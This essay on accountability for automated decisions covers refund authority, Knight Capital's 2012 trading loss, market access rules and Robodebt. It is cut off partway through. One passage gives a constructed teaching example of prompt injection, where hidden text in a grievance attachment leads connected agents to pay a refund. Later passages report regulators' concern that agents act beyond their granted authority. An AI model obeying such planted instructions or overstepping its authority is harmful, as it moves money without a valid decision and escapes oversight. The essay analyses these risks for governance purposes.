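# Accountability and authority design for automated decisions made at machine speed

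## Authority, action and the record of a decision

For decades, organisations have used software to inform decisions about people and money, such as by estimating how likely a loan applicant is to repay, flagging insurance claims that look irregular or calculating how much benefit a household is due. For much of that time, a person decided whether to act on the result. A clerk, for example, read the credit score and then approved or rejected the loan. The *decision interval* is the time between a recommendation and the action that carries it out, when someone can still ask a question, spot a mistake or refuse. Automated systems have shortened that interval, in some cases to a fraction of a second. AI *agents*, systems that use software tools to carry out a series of actions towards a goal someone has set them, extend this change to work that used to need a person at every step, such as editing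 a code base or settling a customer's complaint.

When a clerk approved a loan, the clerk's job usually authorised the decision, the approval left a signature or at least a file, and an applicant with a complaint could find a person to complain to. These safeguards arose almost by accident, and an organisation that removes the clerk has to build them deliberately. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI systems could fail catastrophically, treats recommending an action and executing it as different responsibilities because permission to act directly can change the speed, scope and reversibility of what follows, and it removes a chance for prior review.

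### Four steps in a refund

A customer asks an online shop to refund the forty dollars she paid for a kettle that arrived broken. The refund takes four steps. First, someone or something estimates how likely it is that the claim is genuine (prediction). Someone then proposes paying it (recommendation), and someone with the authority to accept the proposal does so (decision). Finally, a payment instruction goes to the bank and the customer's balance changes (execution).

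Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, argue that none of these steps implies the next and that each raises different questions. They ask whether a prediction is accurate, and whether a recommendation rests on a document that supports it or on an instruction from a stranger. For a decision, they ask whether whoever adopted the recommendation used judgement or acted by reflex, and whether an override was actually available. For an execution, they ask whether the actor had permission and whether anyone can undo the result.

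In a shop with a fraud model and a refunds desk, the model predicts and may also recommend, while an employee decides and issues the refund. If an agent has the refund tool, software does all of this in one run. A language model produces the text "issue the refund", a planning component takes that text as the next step of its plan, and a call to the payment system, with credentials that can move money, pays the customer. Darapaneni and colleagues still distinguish separate events within that run, each of which needs its own control. They write that a system which passes the model's text straight to the tool as a command has no governance at all. That is too strong, because capping the tool at fifty dollars is a form of governance, but a cap only limits how much the agent can pay and doesn't determine whether a particular customer should get the refund.

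Their refund example, constructed for teaching, shows what can go wrong when agents are connected. A state revenue department runs three agents: one reads citizens' grievances, one looks up the file and drafts a response, and one updates records and can pay refunds of up to 5,000 rupees. A grievance arrives with a scanned attachment containing text that a human would miss but the model can read. The text states that the matter was settled in the citizen's favour and orders a refund of 5,000 rupees. The reading agent summarises the attachment faithfully. The drafting agent treats the summary as part of the file and requests the payment, which the paying agent has the tool to make. All of this can happen without a bug in any component or a human decision to pay the refund.

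The same model can therefore need very different safeguards depending on its job. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) sets out four levels of authority for financial firms: assist, recommend, act with approval, and act autonomously. A credit agent that summarises an applicant's file leaves the lending decision to a human reviewer. If the bank authorises the same agent to refuse the loan, it must later be able to explain, audit and review that refusal.

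People still make decisions in such systems, but they make them earlier and in general terms. Hill (2026) points out in *Judgement in the Age of Jev* that a policy can authorise actions in advance and so remove the person who would otherwise have authorised each one at the time. A manager who writes "refund anything under fifty dollars if the fraud score is low" has decided thousands of future refunds. Hill also observes that the costs of prediction, evaluation, judgement and authorisation need not fall together, so a shop can pay almost nothing for fraud scores and still pay as much as before to establish whether that manager was entitled to write the rule.

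### Who was entitled to decide

*Authority* is the right to take a given kind of decision. A person or an office can hold it or delegate it to a system. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, describes it as permission to commit, meaning to commit an organisation's resources or actions. A *grant* is a single act of giving authority. It can take the form of a law, a written policy, a permission setting in software, or an access token (a string of characters that a program presents to prove it may use a service).

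A working token proves access, though people who build software tend to treat it as proof of authority. The payment system will accept any call with a valid credential, including a refund for a product line the manager never meant to cover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that a system's technical access may exceed its authorisation. *Validated authority* means that someone entitled to do so has confirmed that the authority exists, is current and covers the action in question. A grant can pass one of these tests and fail another. It is easy to overlook whether a grant is still current. Darapaneni and colleagues describe an agent that checks a permission at step one of a task and acts at step five, by which time the permission may have lapsed. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) worry about agents that still act on old instructions when the people behind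 them have long since moved on.

Even a valid grant of authority does not determine who controls the outcome. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. In its model, a boss and a subordinate choose among projects whose payoffs neither knows at the start. Each can put in effort to learn the payoffs, and the boss succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. If the boss is informed, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate is informed, the boss does best to accept his proposal, because a blind choice would probably be worse. The subordinate therefore chooses with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*, although he has no formal authority.

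In an invented example, the subordinate is informed 95% of the time. The subordinate controls 9.5% of decisions if the boss is informed 90% of the time, but 85.5% if the boss is informed only 10% of the time, even though the organisation chart is the same. In the model, overload lowers *E*, the probability that the boss is informed, and so does urgency. If the boss can start investigating only once a proposal arrives, and the project soon loses its value, she makes a cursory check and is more likely to rubber-stamp the proposal.

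Given what she knows, the boss in this model is right to approve. How much profit she loses by approving depends on how closely the subordinate's interests match hers, which the model expresses as the share of her best possible profit that she can expect from his favourite project. An AI agent has no career to advance, so that part of the model transfers badly, but a badly specified goal or a planted instruction can create the same gap between its aims and hers. *E* also matters just as much. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this reasoning directly to AI and argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs between them can gain real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. Asking who signed identifies only the holder of formal authority, so an investigator looking for real authority has to ask who knew enough to refuse. Aghion and Tirole suggest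 counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, with a correction for proposals that subordinates never make because they expect a refusal.

They also describe an arrangement between approval and full delegation, in which the subordinate starts a project without permission and the boss may later evaluate it and stop it. Reversing a project that is already running is expensive, so she does it only when the loss from letting it continue is large. An agent that pays refunds all day and is audited in the evening works this way. The arrangement is sensible for refunds on goods such as kettles, but it gives the boss very little control over actions that cannot be reversed.

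### Who has to explain it, and to whom

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens's 2007 article on the institutions of the European Union, defines accountability narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum that an observer can test for. Bovens complained that the word, which is close to a compliment in everyday use, had come to resemble a dustbin filled with good intentions. Under his definition, the actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be an official or a whole organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist.

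Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include the possibility of sanctions. Bovens included it because it separates being held to account from merely providing information. He chose the looser word "consequences" because many ombudsmen cannot formally punish anyone but still get people redress. Transparency falls short of his definition, since an organisation can publish everything without any particular body examining it. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens later distinguished accountability as a virtue, which is a quality people praise in officials, from accountability as a mechanism, which is the arrangement of actor and forum. The second sense is the useful one for automated decisions, because one can check for each system whether an identifiable person or body has to explain a decision to a forum that can question it and impose consequences.

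Air Canada came close to arguing in a refund case that its chatbot, and not the airline, was responsible for the chatbot's answer to a customer. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, booking a flight after a grandmother's death, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares, and it suggested that customers could apply for them retroactively. They could not, and the airline refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline disputed its liability for the chatbot's answer. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which it called "a remarkable submission", CTV News reported. It treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and made the airline pay. California has since taken a similar position in Assembly Bill 316, in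 effect since 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the statute removes the defence that the AI system, and not the company, caused the harm.

So the company answers for the error, at least in those two places. Neither rule identifies the person inside the company who should have caught it, or helps a forum reconstruct why the system did what it did. To do that, a forum needs a *decision record*, which is an account, made when the decision is taken, of what was decided, by whom, under which rule and on what grounds. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that organisations make this record before anyone acts on the decision. They add that a record provides answerability, but accountability also requires that the explanation can lead to correction, repair or sanction.

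Logs of what an agent did are the raw material for such records, and builders have documented them better than any other part. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) reviews 63 public documents about agent systems, 46 of them research papers, and notes which safeguards are clearly visible in each. Monitoring traces were visible in 37 documents, points at which someone could halt the agent before it acted in 6, ways of recovering from a wrong action in 2, and a way for an affected person to contest the action in 1. These counts don't measure how common the safeguards are in practice, because the documents were chosen for their technical detail and would not show controls that companies keep private. They do fit the paper's argument, which builds on Bovens, that a log may be evidence within an accountability procedure but cannot replace it.

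Agents also make the record harder to write. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) explains that a decision record is normally designed for one bounded event, with inputs, a rule or model, and an output. An agent's run is a branching graph of smaller decisions, each with its own inputs and reasoning, often spread over several agents. In the revenue department's refund, the decision to pay might be the summary, the draft or the tool call. Someone has to choose which of these counts as the decision before anyone can record who made it.

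### How faults add up

When a decision leaves no record, the fault is limited to that decision. The next one may be perfectly recorded, and filling one gap does not fill the others. But a single invalid grant of authority affects every decision made under it, however careful and well documented those decisions are.

In a hypothetical example, one refund desk handles 400 decisions a day and another handles 40,000. At both desks, 2% of decisions leave no record, and one grant of authority that covers 10% of decisions is invalid, but nobody finds out for 90 days.

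| | 400 decisions a day | 40,000 decisions a day |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions without a record after 30 days | 240 | 24,000 |
| Decisions under the invalid grant after 90 days | 3,600 | 360,000 |

All of this growth is proportional to the number of decisions. The large desk makes a hundred times as many decisions as the small one and has a hundred times as many faults, so its error *rate* is no worse. Speed might also change the share of decisions that are faulty. That share could rise if hurried reviewers stop reading, or fall because software that logs every payment will omit fewer entries than a tired clerk. Determining the effect of speed requires evidence from each case.

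Even proportional growth is serious, because repair work grows with the number of tainted decisions. If re-examining one tainted refund takes a person fifteen minutes, the small desk needs 900 hours, about half a working year for one employee. The large desk needs 90,000 hours, or roughly fifty working years. The two kinds of fault also compound, because missing records hide tainted decisions. If the records name the grant behind each decision, a search will find the tainted decisions that have records. If the 2% without records are spread evenly, the search will miss 72 tainted decisions at the small desk and 7,200 at the large one.

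An American labour case is an example of a single defective grant of authority, though it did not involve automated decisions. The National Labor Relations Board, which rules on disputes between employers, workers and unions, has five seats. On 20 December 2007, with one seat vacant and two more about to be, it delegated its powers to a group of three members. Eleven days later, one member's term expired, and the other two continued deciding cases as a quorum of the group. On 17 June 2010 the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that they could not do this, according to SCOTUSblog's *New Process Steel v. National Labor Relations Board*. The ruling did not depend on whether their decisions were well reasoned. The two members had by then issued nearly 600 decisions over 27 months, and the contractors' association AGC (2010) told its members that the ruling effectively invalidated them.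 The law firm Fisher Phillips counted more than 70 that parties had challenged in the appeal courts.

Four of the nine justices thought the two members did have authority, so the word "validated" should be used with care. Checking a grant sometimes means looking up an expiry date and sometimes means answering a legal question on which competent people are closely divided. The board took more than two years to issue 600 doubtful decisions, while the large refund desk makes that many in under 22 minutes.

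### Exposure, and what would have to grow

*Exposure* puts that difference into a formula. It is the number of decisions a faulty process takes before someone stops it:

exposure = rate of decisions × (time to detect the fault + time to stop the process)

Multiplying the number of decisions by the average loss per decision gives the total loss in money. If each of the 360,000 refunds under the bad grant was for forty dollars, the shop paid out 14.4 million dollars without authority, though it would have owed some of those customers the money anyway. The formula assumes a steady rate of decisions and similar stakes for each, so it is of little use for a process in which one decision in a million is disastrous.

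The large desk can match the small desk's 240 gaps a month by cutting its unrecorded share from 2% to 0.02%, which good logging software might achieve. But better logging would not reduce the number of decisions made under the bad grant. To keep that number at 3,600, the large desk has to find and withdraw the grant in 0.9 days instead of 90. If both desks must stop a faulty process within 400 decisions, the small desk has a full day and the large desk has 14 minutes and 24 seconds, including on nights and weekends. A limit set in advance, such as a daily ceiling on total refunds, caps the day's loss however fast the desk makes decisions.

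Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* asks which mechanisms of accountability would grow if an institution's use of an AI system increased a hundredfold. It asks who would review the additional decisions, who could stop the system, and who could investigate a failure and answer to the person affected. The essay defines the *accountability lag* as the widening gap between the rate of action and the rate at which institutions can govern it, and attributes the lag to marginal cost. One more automated action costs almost nothing, but accounting for a disputed one takes human attention to the particular case. The essay borrows "elasticity" from economics to describe how much an institution's capacity to explain, intervene, hear challenges and correct itself grows with its operations. When elasticity is low, each expansion adds what the essay calls governance debt.

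The essay reports no measurements of this elasticity, and a single figure for a whole institution would hide large differences between the mechanisms. Logging grows automatically because each new action creates its own entry. A *stop control*, meaning a person's power or an automatic rule that halts a running system, does not need to be duplicated as actions increase. The same switch can halt 400 refunds a day or 40,000, but at the higher rate someone must pull it a hundred times sooner to let through no more refunds. Appeals grow with the number of people who are refused and know how to complain.

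A hundredfold increase in decisions strains human review. *Verification capacity* is the number of decisions a reviewer can understand, rather than merely sign, in a given time, and nobody has a good figure for it when the decisions come from agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says it is crucial to establish how many agents a human expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that one employee can properly check 80 refunds a day. Five employees can then check every refund at the small desk. The large desk would need 500 employees, and if it keeps its five, they can understand only one in every hundred decisions that the shop makes in their name.

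## Knight Capital's 2012 trading loss and the US market access rule

On 1 August 2012 the American brokerage Knight Capital Americas sent the stock market millions of orders that no customer had asked for and lost more than $460 million. This happened because a technician had copied a software update to only seven of eight servers. Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in shares listed in the United States. A federal rule already required it to guard against accidents of this kind.

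The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, investigated Knight, and the firm settled without admitting or denying the findings. The settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes the morning in enough detail to put real figures into the exposure formula.

### The morning of 1 August

Knight's router, SMARS, split a customer's order (the "parent") into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues. An old feature of the router, Power Peg, used a counter to add up the shares already traded and stop the child orders once the parent was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where other software could still call it. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and didn't retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop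 sending child orders once the parent was filled.

In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Knight intended the code to replace Power Peg, but reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. The flag would start the new feature on servers with the new code, but it would start Power Peg on any server that still had the old code.

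Knight installed the update in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one server. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required a second check.

At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, 89 minutes before the market opened, SMARS was processing customers' orders for early trading when an internal system began emailing a group of Knight staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". The system sent 97 of these emails before 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, staff generally didn't read them as they came in, and nobody acted on them.

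When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending child orders for each parent order, regardless of how many shares had already traded. Another part of Knight's system registered that the parent orders were complete, but the router never received that information.

At the opening, senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in the "33 Account", which temporarily held trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account also held positions from other sources, so staff could not quickly tell what was filling it. Knight's technology team looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Reverting to the previous version is an ordinary response to a bad update, but here that version contained the fault.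 Orders kept arriving with the flag set, so those seven servers began running Power Peg too.

Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then, 212 customer orders had led to 4 million completed trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 of those stocks and sold about $3.15 billion in the other 74. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up more than half the volume, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

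Each of the 212 orders authorized Knight to trade a set quantity. That authority ended once Knight had traded that quantity, but the router made nearly 19,000 trades per order on average. The trading venues executed them because they came from a broker with valid access. On the eighth server, a counter was supposed to check whether a customer's authority had run out, but Knight had accidentally disabled it seven years earlier.

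### Exposure by the second

Knight's losses averaged about $10.2 million a minute over 45 minutes, or $170,000 a second. The router made about 89,000 trades a minute, or nearly 1,500 a second.

| Time until the router stops | Trades | Loss | Saving against the actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 7,400 | $0.9 million | $459 million |
| 1 minute | 89,000 | $10 million | $450 million |
| 5 minutes | 444,000 | $51 million | $409 million |
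| 45 minutes | 4 million | $460 million | none |

Knight probably lost money more slowly in the first minutes than later, because the rollback spread the fault to more servers partway through and a firm can sell a small unwanted position more easily than a huge one. An early stop would therefore probably have saved slightly more than the table shows.

Knight had set a limit that could have stopped the router almost at once. It capped the 33 Account's gross position (purchases plus sales) at $2 million. The unwanted trades added an average of about $2.5 million a second, so they would have reached the limit in less than a second. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. Its main risk screen, PMON, showed positions only after trades had happened and raised no automatic alerts. It also didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them, and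 it fell behind when volumes were high. Knight did have the technology for automatic shutdowns, since one of its trading groups already used it to stop certain strategies that exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

Senior staff saw the positions at the opening, so Knight spent most of the 45 minutes trying to stop the fault and very little detecting it. Knight had no procedure for a serious incident, and its technologists tried to diagnose the router while it was still connected to the market. The SEC concluded that they had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Disconnecting a healthy router by mistake would have cost Knight some business and annoyed its customers, but at $10 million a minute, waiting for a diagnosis cost far more.

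### What Rule 15c3-5 requires

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. It covers brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange or a similar venue, or that let customers do so under the broker's identifier. *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) contains the version in force when Knight's accident happened.

The rule centres on automatic limits that apply before an order leaves the firm. The broker's controls must reject orders that would take the firm or a customer over a preset credit or capital threshold, fall outside set limits on price or size, or look like duplicates. People choose these limits in advance and software applies them to every order, so the check can keep up with the trading. A person watching PMON could react only after trades had happened.

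The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so a customer that trades through the broker's connection and wants to trade as much as possible cannot set its own limits. The one exception is that the broker may assign specific regulatory controls, by written contract and after a thorough check, to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the final client better. The broker cannot assign the financial limits, and it stays responsible for the whole system.

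| Provision | What the broker must do | What the SEC found at Knight |
|---|---|---|
| (b) | Maintain and document risk controls and supervisory procedures | Inadequate: an incomplete written description, and no adequate procedures for installing router code or handling incidents |
| (c)(1)(i) | Reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds | Missing: no firm-wide threshold could block an order |
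| (c)(1)(ii) | Reject orders with a wrong price or size, and duplicates | Inadequate: controls before the router, but not enough between the router and the market |
| (c)(2) | Meet regulatory requirements before orders go out, and admit only approved people and accounts | No finding under this provision, though Knight broke separate short-selling rules |
| (d) | Keep direct and exclusive control | No finding against Knight |
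| (e)(1) | Review the controls at least once a year | Inadequate: reviews that never considered a malfunction in the router |
| (e)(2) | Have the chief executive certify compliance every year | Defective: a certificate that did not certify compliance |

Knight put considerable work into complying with the rule. Its compliance department listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that they satisfied the rule. This process could identify controls that didn't work, but not ones that were missing. Knight's written description initially omitted a major trading group, and it omitted another desk until July 2012, nearly a year after the deadline. Reviewers had to spend much of their time correcting the description before they could evaluate anything in it.

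Knight also had an earlier warning in October 2011, when a trading desk used leftover test data to generate live prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist. According to the SEC, it did not consider more broadly whether it could stop erroneous orders from any system, whatever the cause.

In March 2012, Knight's chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, but the rule required him to certify that the controls themselves complied. The SEC accepted that this was an unintentional drafting error and that he believed he was certifying compliance. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar error. A yearly signature is useful because it gives a regulator a named person to question, but none of the nine people who signed at Knight knew that the router could trade without limit.

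Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight had lost that much in about 70 seconds, at the average rate, so it lost far more on its own trades than it paid the regulator. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review its software development, capital thresholds and incident plans. This was accountability in Bovens's sense, with the SEC as the forum. But the order charges only the company and doesn't hold any individual responsible for the unchecked server or the unconnected limit.

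### The European version

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually known as RTS 6, applies many of the same ideas to investment firms that trade by algorithm. Britain kept a version of it after leaving the EU. RTS 6 often specifies the control a firm must use, whereas the American rule requires controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risk.

One of these is a stop control, called "kill functionality" in the regulation. A firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the venues it uses. To do this, it must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Knight's staff lacked this kind of knowledge when they watched the 33 Account fill up. Cancelling orders would not have been enough to save Knight, though, because it doesn't reverse completed trades or stop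 a faulty router from sending new orders.

RTS 6 controls new orders through an "execution throttle", which counts how many times a trading strategy has run. After a preset number of repetitions, the system switches itself off until a designated employee turns it back on, so an identifiable person has to decide to resume trading. Knight's router, by contrast, kept running until someone worked out how to stop it.

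Firms must also monitor their algorithms in real time and generate alerts within five seconds of an event. Knight would still have lost about $850,000 in five seconds at its average rate of loss, which is why the regulation also requires limits that apply before an order goes out. The trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk control function that doesn't report to that trader must both do the monitoring.

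The rules on software changes address the cause of Knight's accident more directly. A firm must test its algorithms away from the live market and check each year that its systems can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months. A person designated by senior management must authorise each deployment or substantial update. The firm must record what each material change was, when it happened, and who made and approved it. This is close to a decision record, but it covers the decision to change the algorithm rather than the algorithm's own decisions. If Knight had kept such a record for each server, the eighth would have had no entry. High-frequency firms must also keep records of their orders in a prescribed format.

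Firms sometimes want to send an order that their own controls have blocked. RTS 6 allows this only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the order, and a designated individual must authorise it.

The yearly check also differs from the American one. A firm's risk management function writes a validation report on the algorithms, the approval process and the firm's overall compliance. Internal auditors, if the firm has them, examine the report, senior management approves it, and the firm must fix any deficiencies it lists. More people review the evidence than under a chief executive's certificate, but responsibility is also spread across more people.

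### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), checked how ten firms that trade with their own money were applying RTS 6. According to its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), all ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. Many applied these controls at an internal gateway, so an order in breach could not leave the firm. Firms generally introduced new algorithms slowly, some with small pilot trades that staff examined closely. On these points, the industry's practice seems much better than Knight's was in 2012.

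The weaknesses were mostly about who was responsible. The FCA expects firms to keep an inventory of their algorithms, and most had a complete one, but some inventories did not name the people approved to operate each algorithm. Some firms had not clearly defined or documented who owned the pre-trade controls. A limit without an owner will still block orders, but it's unclear who should notice when it has become too loose. Some firms also had out-of-date policies, and some self-assessments skipped parts of the regulation. The FCA asked for attestations, which are formal assurances from a firm, to ensure progress. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), its answer to a freedom-of-information request, reports that two firms were involved.

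The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators in the EU, ran a larger exercise in 2024, prompted by a sudden crash in Nordic markets in 2022. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had pre-trade controls, but that their practices often diverged and were "not always robust". The briefing is not binding. It states that firms must have hard blocks, which neither a trader nor a trading desk can override alone. Soft blocks warn a trader, who may then go ahead.

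ESMA also addresses a fault very close to Knight's. In a briefing issued more than thirteen years after Knight's loss, it tells supervisors that limits on individual child orders are not sufficient. Firms should also add up the child orders and check that the total does not exceed the parent order, as Knight's counter once did. Knight's average execution was only about 99 shares, so a limit on the size of individual orders would probably have let most of them through.

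ESMA rejects some firms' argument that they fall outside the rules because a trader approves every order before it goes out. It considers a firm to be trading by algorithm if an algorithm has chosen the timing, price or quantity, even if a person submits the order. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the trader has formal authority, while the algorithm may have much of the real authority.

### AI agents at the brokers

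RTS 6 does not mention AI, but ESMA expects firms to account for it. ESMA worries that a firm may adjust a model in many small steps, none big enough to trigger a new test, that together change its behaviour substantially. Firms must also be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. If they buy an algorithm from a supplier, they must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent.

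In the United States, much of the guidance on agents has come from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. Its annual oversight report first discussed the risks of agents in December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Greg Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, later described what member firms had told its staff in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*. The agents firms were beginning to explore included some that devise trading strategies and execute the trades. Ruppert warns that agents may act beyond the authority their user gave or intended, and that a long chain of reasoning can make an outcome hard to trace. He adds that existing securities rules apply to agents because FINRA intends its rules to be technology-neutral.

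The next report, which FINRA published on 7 December 2026, gives more practical advice. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, reports that a quarter of member firms had told FINRA they used generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. The safeguards that FINRA suggests for agents include narrow access to systems, detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut the agent down, and keeping agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems. A firm that follows the last suggestion cannot run a trade execution agent.

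Professional traders seem comfortable with that. *Agentic traders 'a long way off,' say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that they expect agents that trade to remain a long way off, partly because an agent could go rogue. They also have jobs to protect, which is a reason to discount their forecast. Retail brokerage is moving faster. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reports that Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee wrote to the SEC's chairman that agentic trading on retail platforms raises serious questions about brokers' responsibilities and AI developers' accountability.

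The market access rule would catch some of an agent's mistakes. An agent stuck in a loop, sending the same order thousands of times, would run into the checks for duplicates and the capital threshold, as a conventional algorithm should. But if a customer asks an agent to sell a hundred shares of one company and it sells a hundred shares of another, the order would pass every control, because the account is approved, the price is normal and the order is small.

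### Where trading is a special case

Automatic limits suit trading unusually well. Every position has a price, so a firm can add up trades in 154 different stocks and compare the total with a single limit. It can also check the smaller orders it sends to the market against the quantity in the customer's original order. Most decisions about people have no such figure, so finding out whether a refusal was wrong means reviewing the case again. The harms from a wrongly refused visa and a wrongly refused student loan also have no common unit, and an agency that counts each as one error learns little about how much harm it did.

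Knight was also losing its own money. The unwanted positions appeared on its screens within moments, and its managers had a strong incentive to stop them growing. When an organisation wrongly refuses to pay people, those people bear the loss, and the error may look like a saving in the organisation's accounts. The fault can then go undetected for months or years, so a control that stops the system in a second does very little to reduce the total loss.

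Regulators could write the market access rule because orders reach an exchange through a broker's connection, where the law can require a check. A firm still has to put the check at the right point on that path. Knight had controls on orders entering its router but too few on orders leaving it. If an agent can send email, change files and make payments, a limit on one of these does not restrict the others.

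Halting a trading system is also relatively harmless, though it can disrupt the market, and RTS 6 requires firms to be able to shut an algorithm down without doing so. A benefits office that stops all payments when it reaches a daily ceiling protects its budget but leaves people without rent money. Someone there has to decide in advance which payments continue during a stop and who may restart the rest.

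## Robodebt: automated welfare debts without legal authority

Between 2015 and 2019, under a scheme known as Robodebt, the Australian government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients, using a calculation that the law did not allow. These people bore the loss, and the government had counted the debts as savings in its budget.

Robodebt was a rule-based system, not an AI agent. It compared figures and divided one number by another, with no trained model and no ability to choose its next step. The lawyer Raymond Sun, quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, said it "was not technically an AI system". But its central fault was in the authority behind its decisions, and a more capable system with the same authority would have had the same fault.

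Much of the evidence comes from a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces the overview of the Commission's findings in full.

### How averaging created debts

Australian social security law bases a person's benefit on what they earned each fortnight. Recipients reported those earnings to the Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid the benefits. The tax office instead had the total that each employer had paid the person over a period, often the whole financial year.

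Robodebt compared the two. If they didn't match, DHS sent the person a letter telling them to explain the difference online. If the person did not reply, could not disprove the employer's figure or simply confirmed it, the system spread the total evenly over the fortnights in the employer's period. It then recalculated the benefit for each fortnight as if the person had earned the average, and treated any excess payment as a debt. DHS could add a 10% penalty, deduct the money from current benefits, send debt collectors or take the person's tax refund.

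In a simplified example, the full benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims the benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Her employer paid her $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight over the year. At that income, she would be due only $150 a fortnight, so the system calculates that DHS overpaid her by $450 in each of the 13 fortnights. Although she owes nothing, it bills her for $5,850, or $6,435 with the penalty.

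A second person has the same job and earnings but dishonestly claims the benefit during the 13 fortnights he works.

| | Honest claimant | Dishonest claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in the year | $26,000 | $26,000 |
| Benefit received | $7,800 | $7,800 |
| Benefit due | $7,800 | $0 |
| Debt actually owed | $0 | $7,800 |
| Debt found by averaging | $5,850 | $5,850 |

Averaging can't tell these two people apart, because a yearly total contains no information about which fortnights the money arrived in.

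An honest claimant could in principle correct the mistake by sending in her payslips, but DHS's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, and DHS was asking about earnings from as long as five years earlier. DHS sent many letters to old addresses and left out the compliance division's phone number so that people would respond online. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact. Some of those who went online confirmed a correct yearly total without being warned that DHS would average it. According to the Royal Commission, by 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

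### The advice before launch

A second department, the Department of Social Services (DSS), was responsible for welfare policy and the legislation behind it. DHS officials described their idea to DSS in October 2014. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved, reconstructs what happened next from emails and testimony.

On 7 November 2014, a DSS policy official advised colleagues that averaging "does not accord with legislation". He couldn't see how a DHS official could validly decide the amount of a debt this way, and warned that the department could not let such debts reach a tribunal. On 18 December, an in-house lawyer gave more cautious formal advice in one sentence, concluding that an averaged debt "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework".

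DSS did not share this advice with DHS at first. According to LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales, the Royal Commission found no evidence that DHS received the November advice at the time. One DSS official later testified that she had found the proposal laughable, and another that it was so bad he had wanted to swear, but neither had told DHS this.

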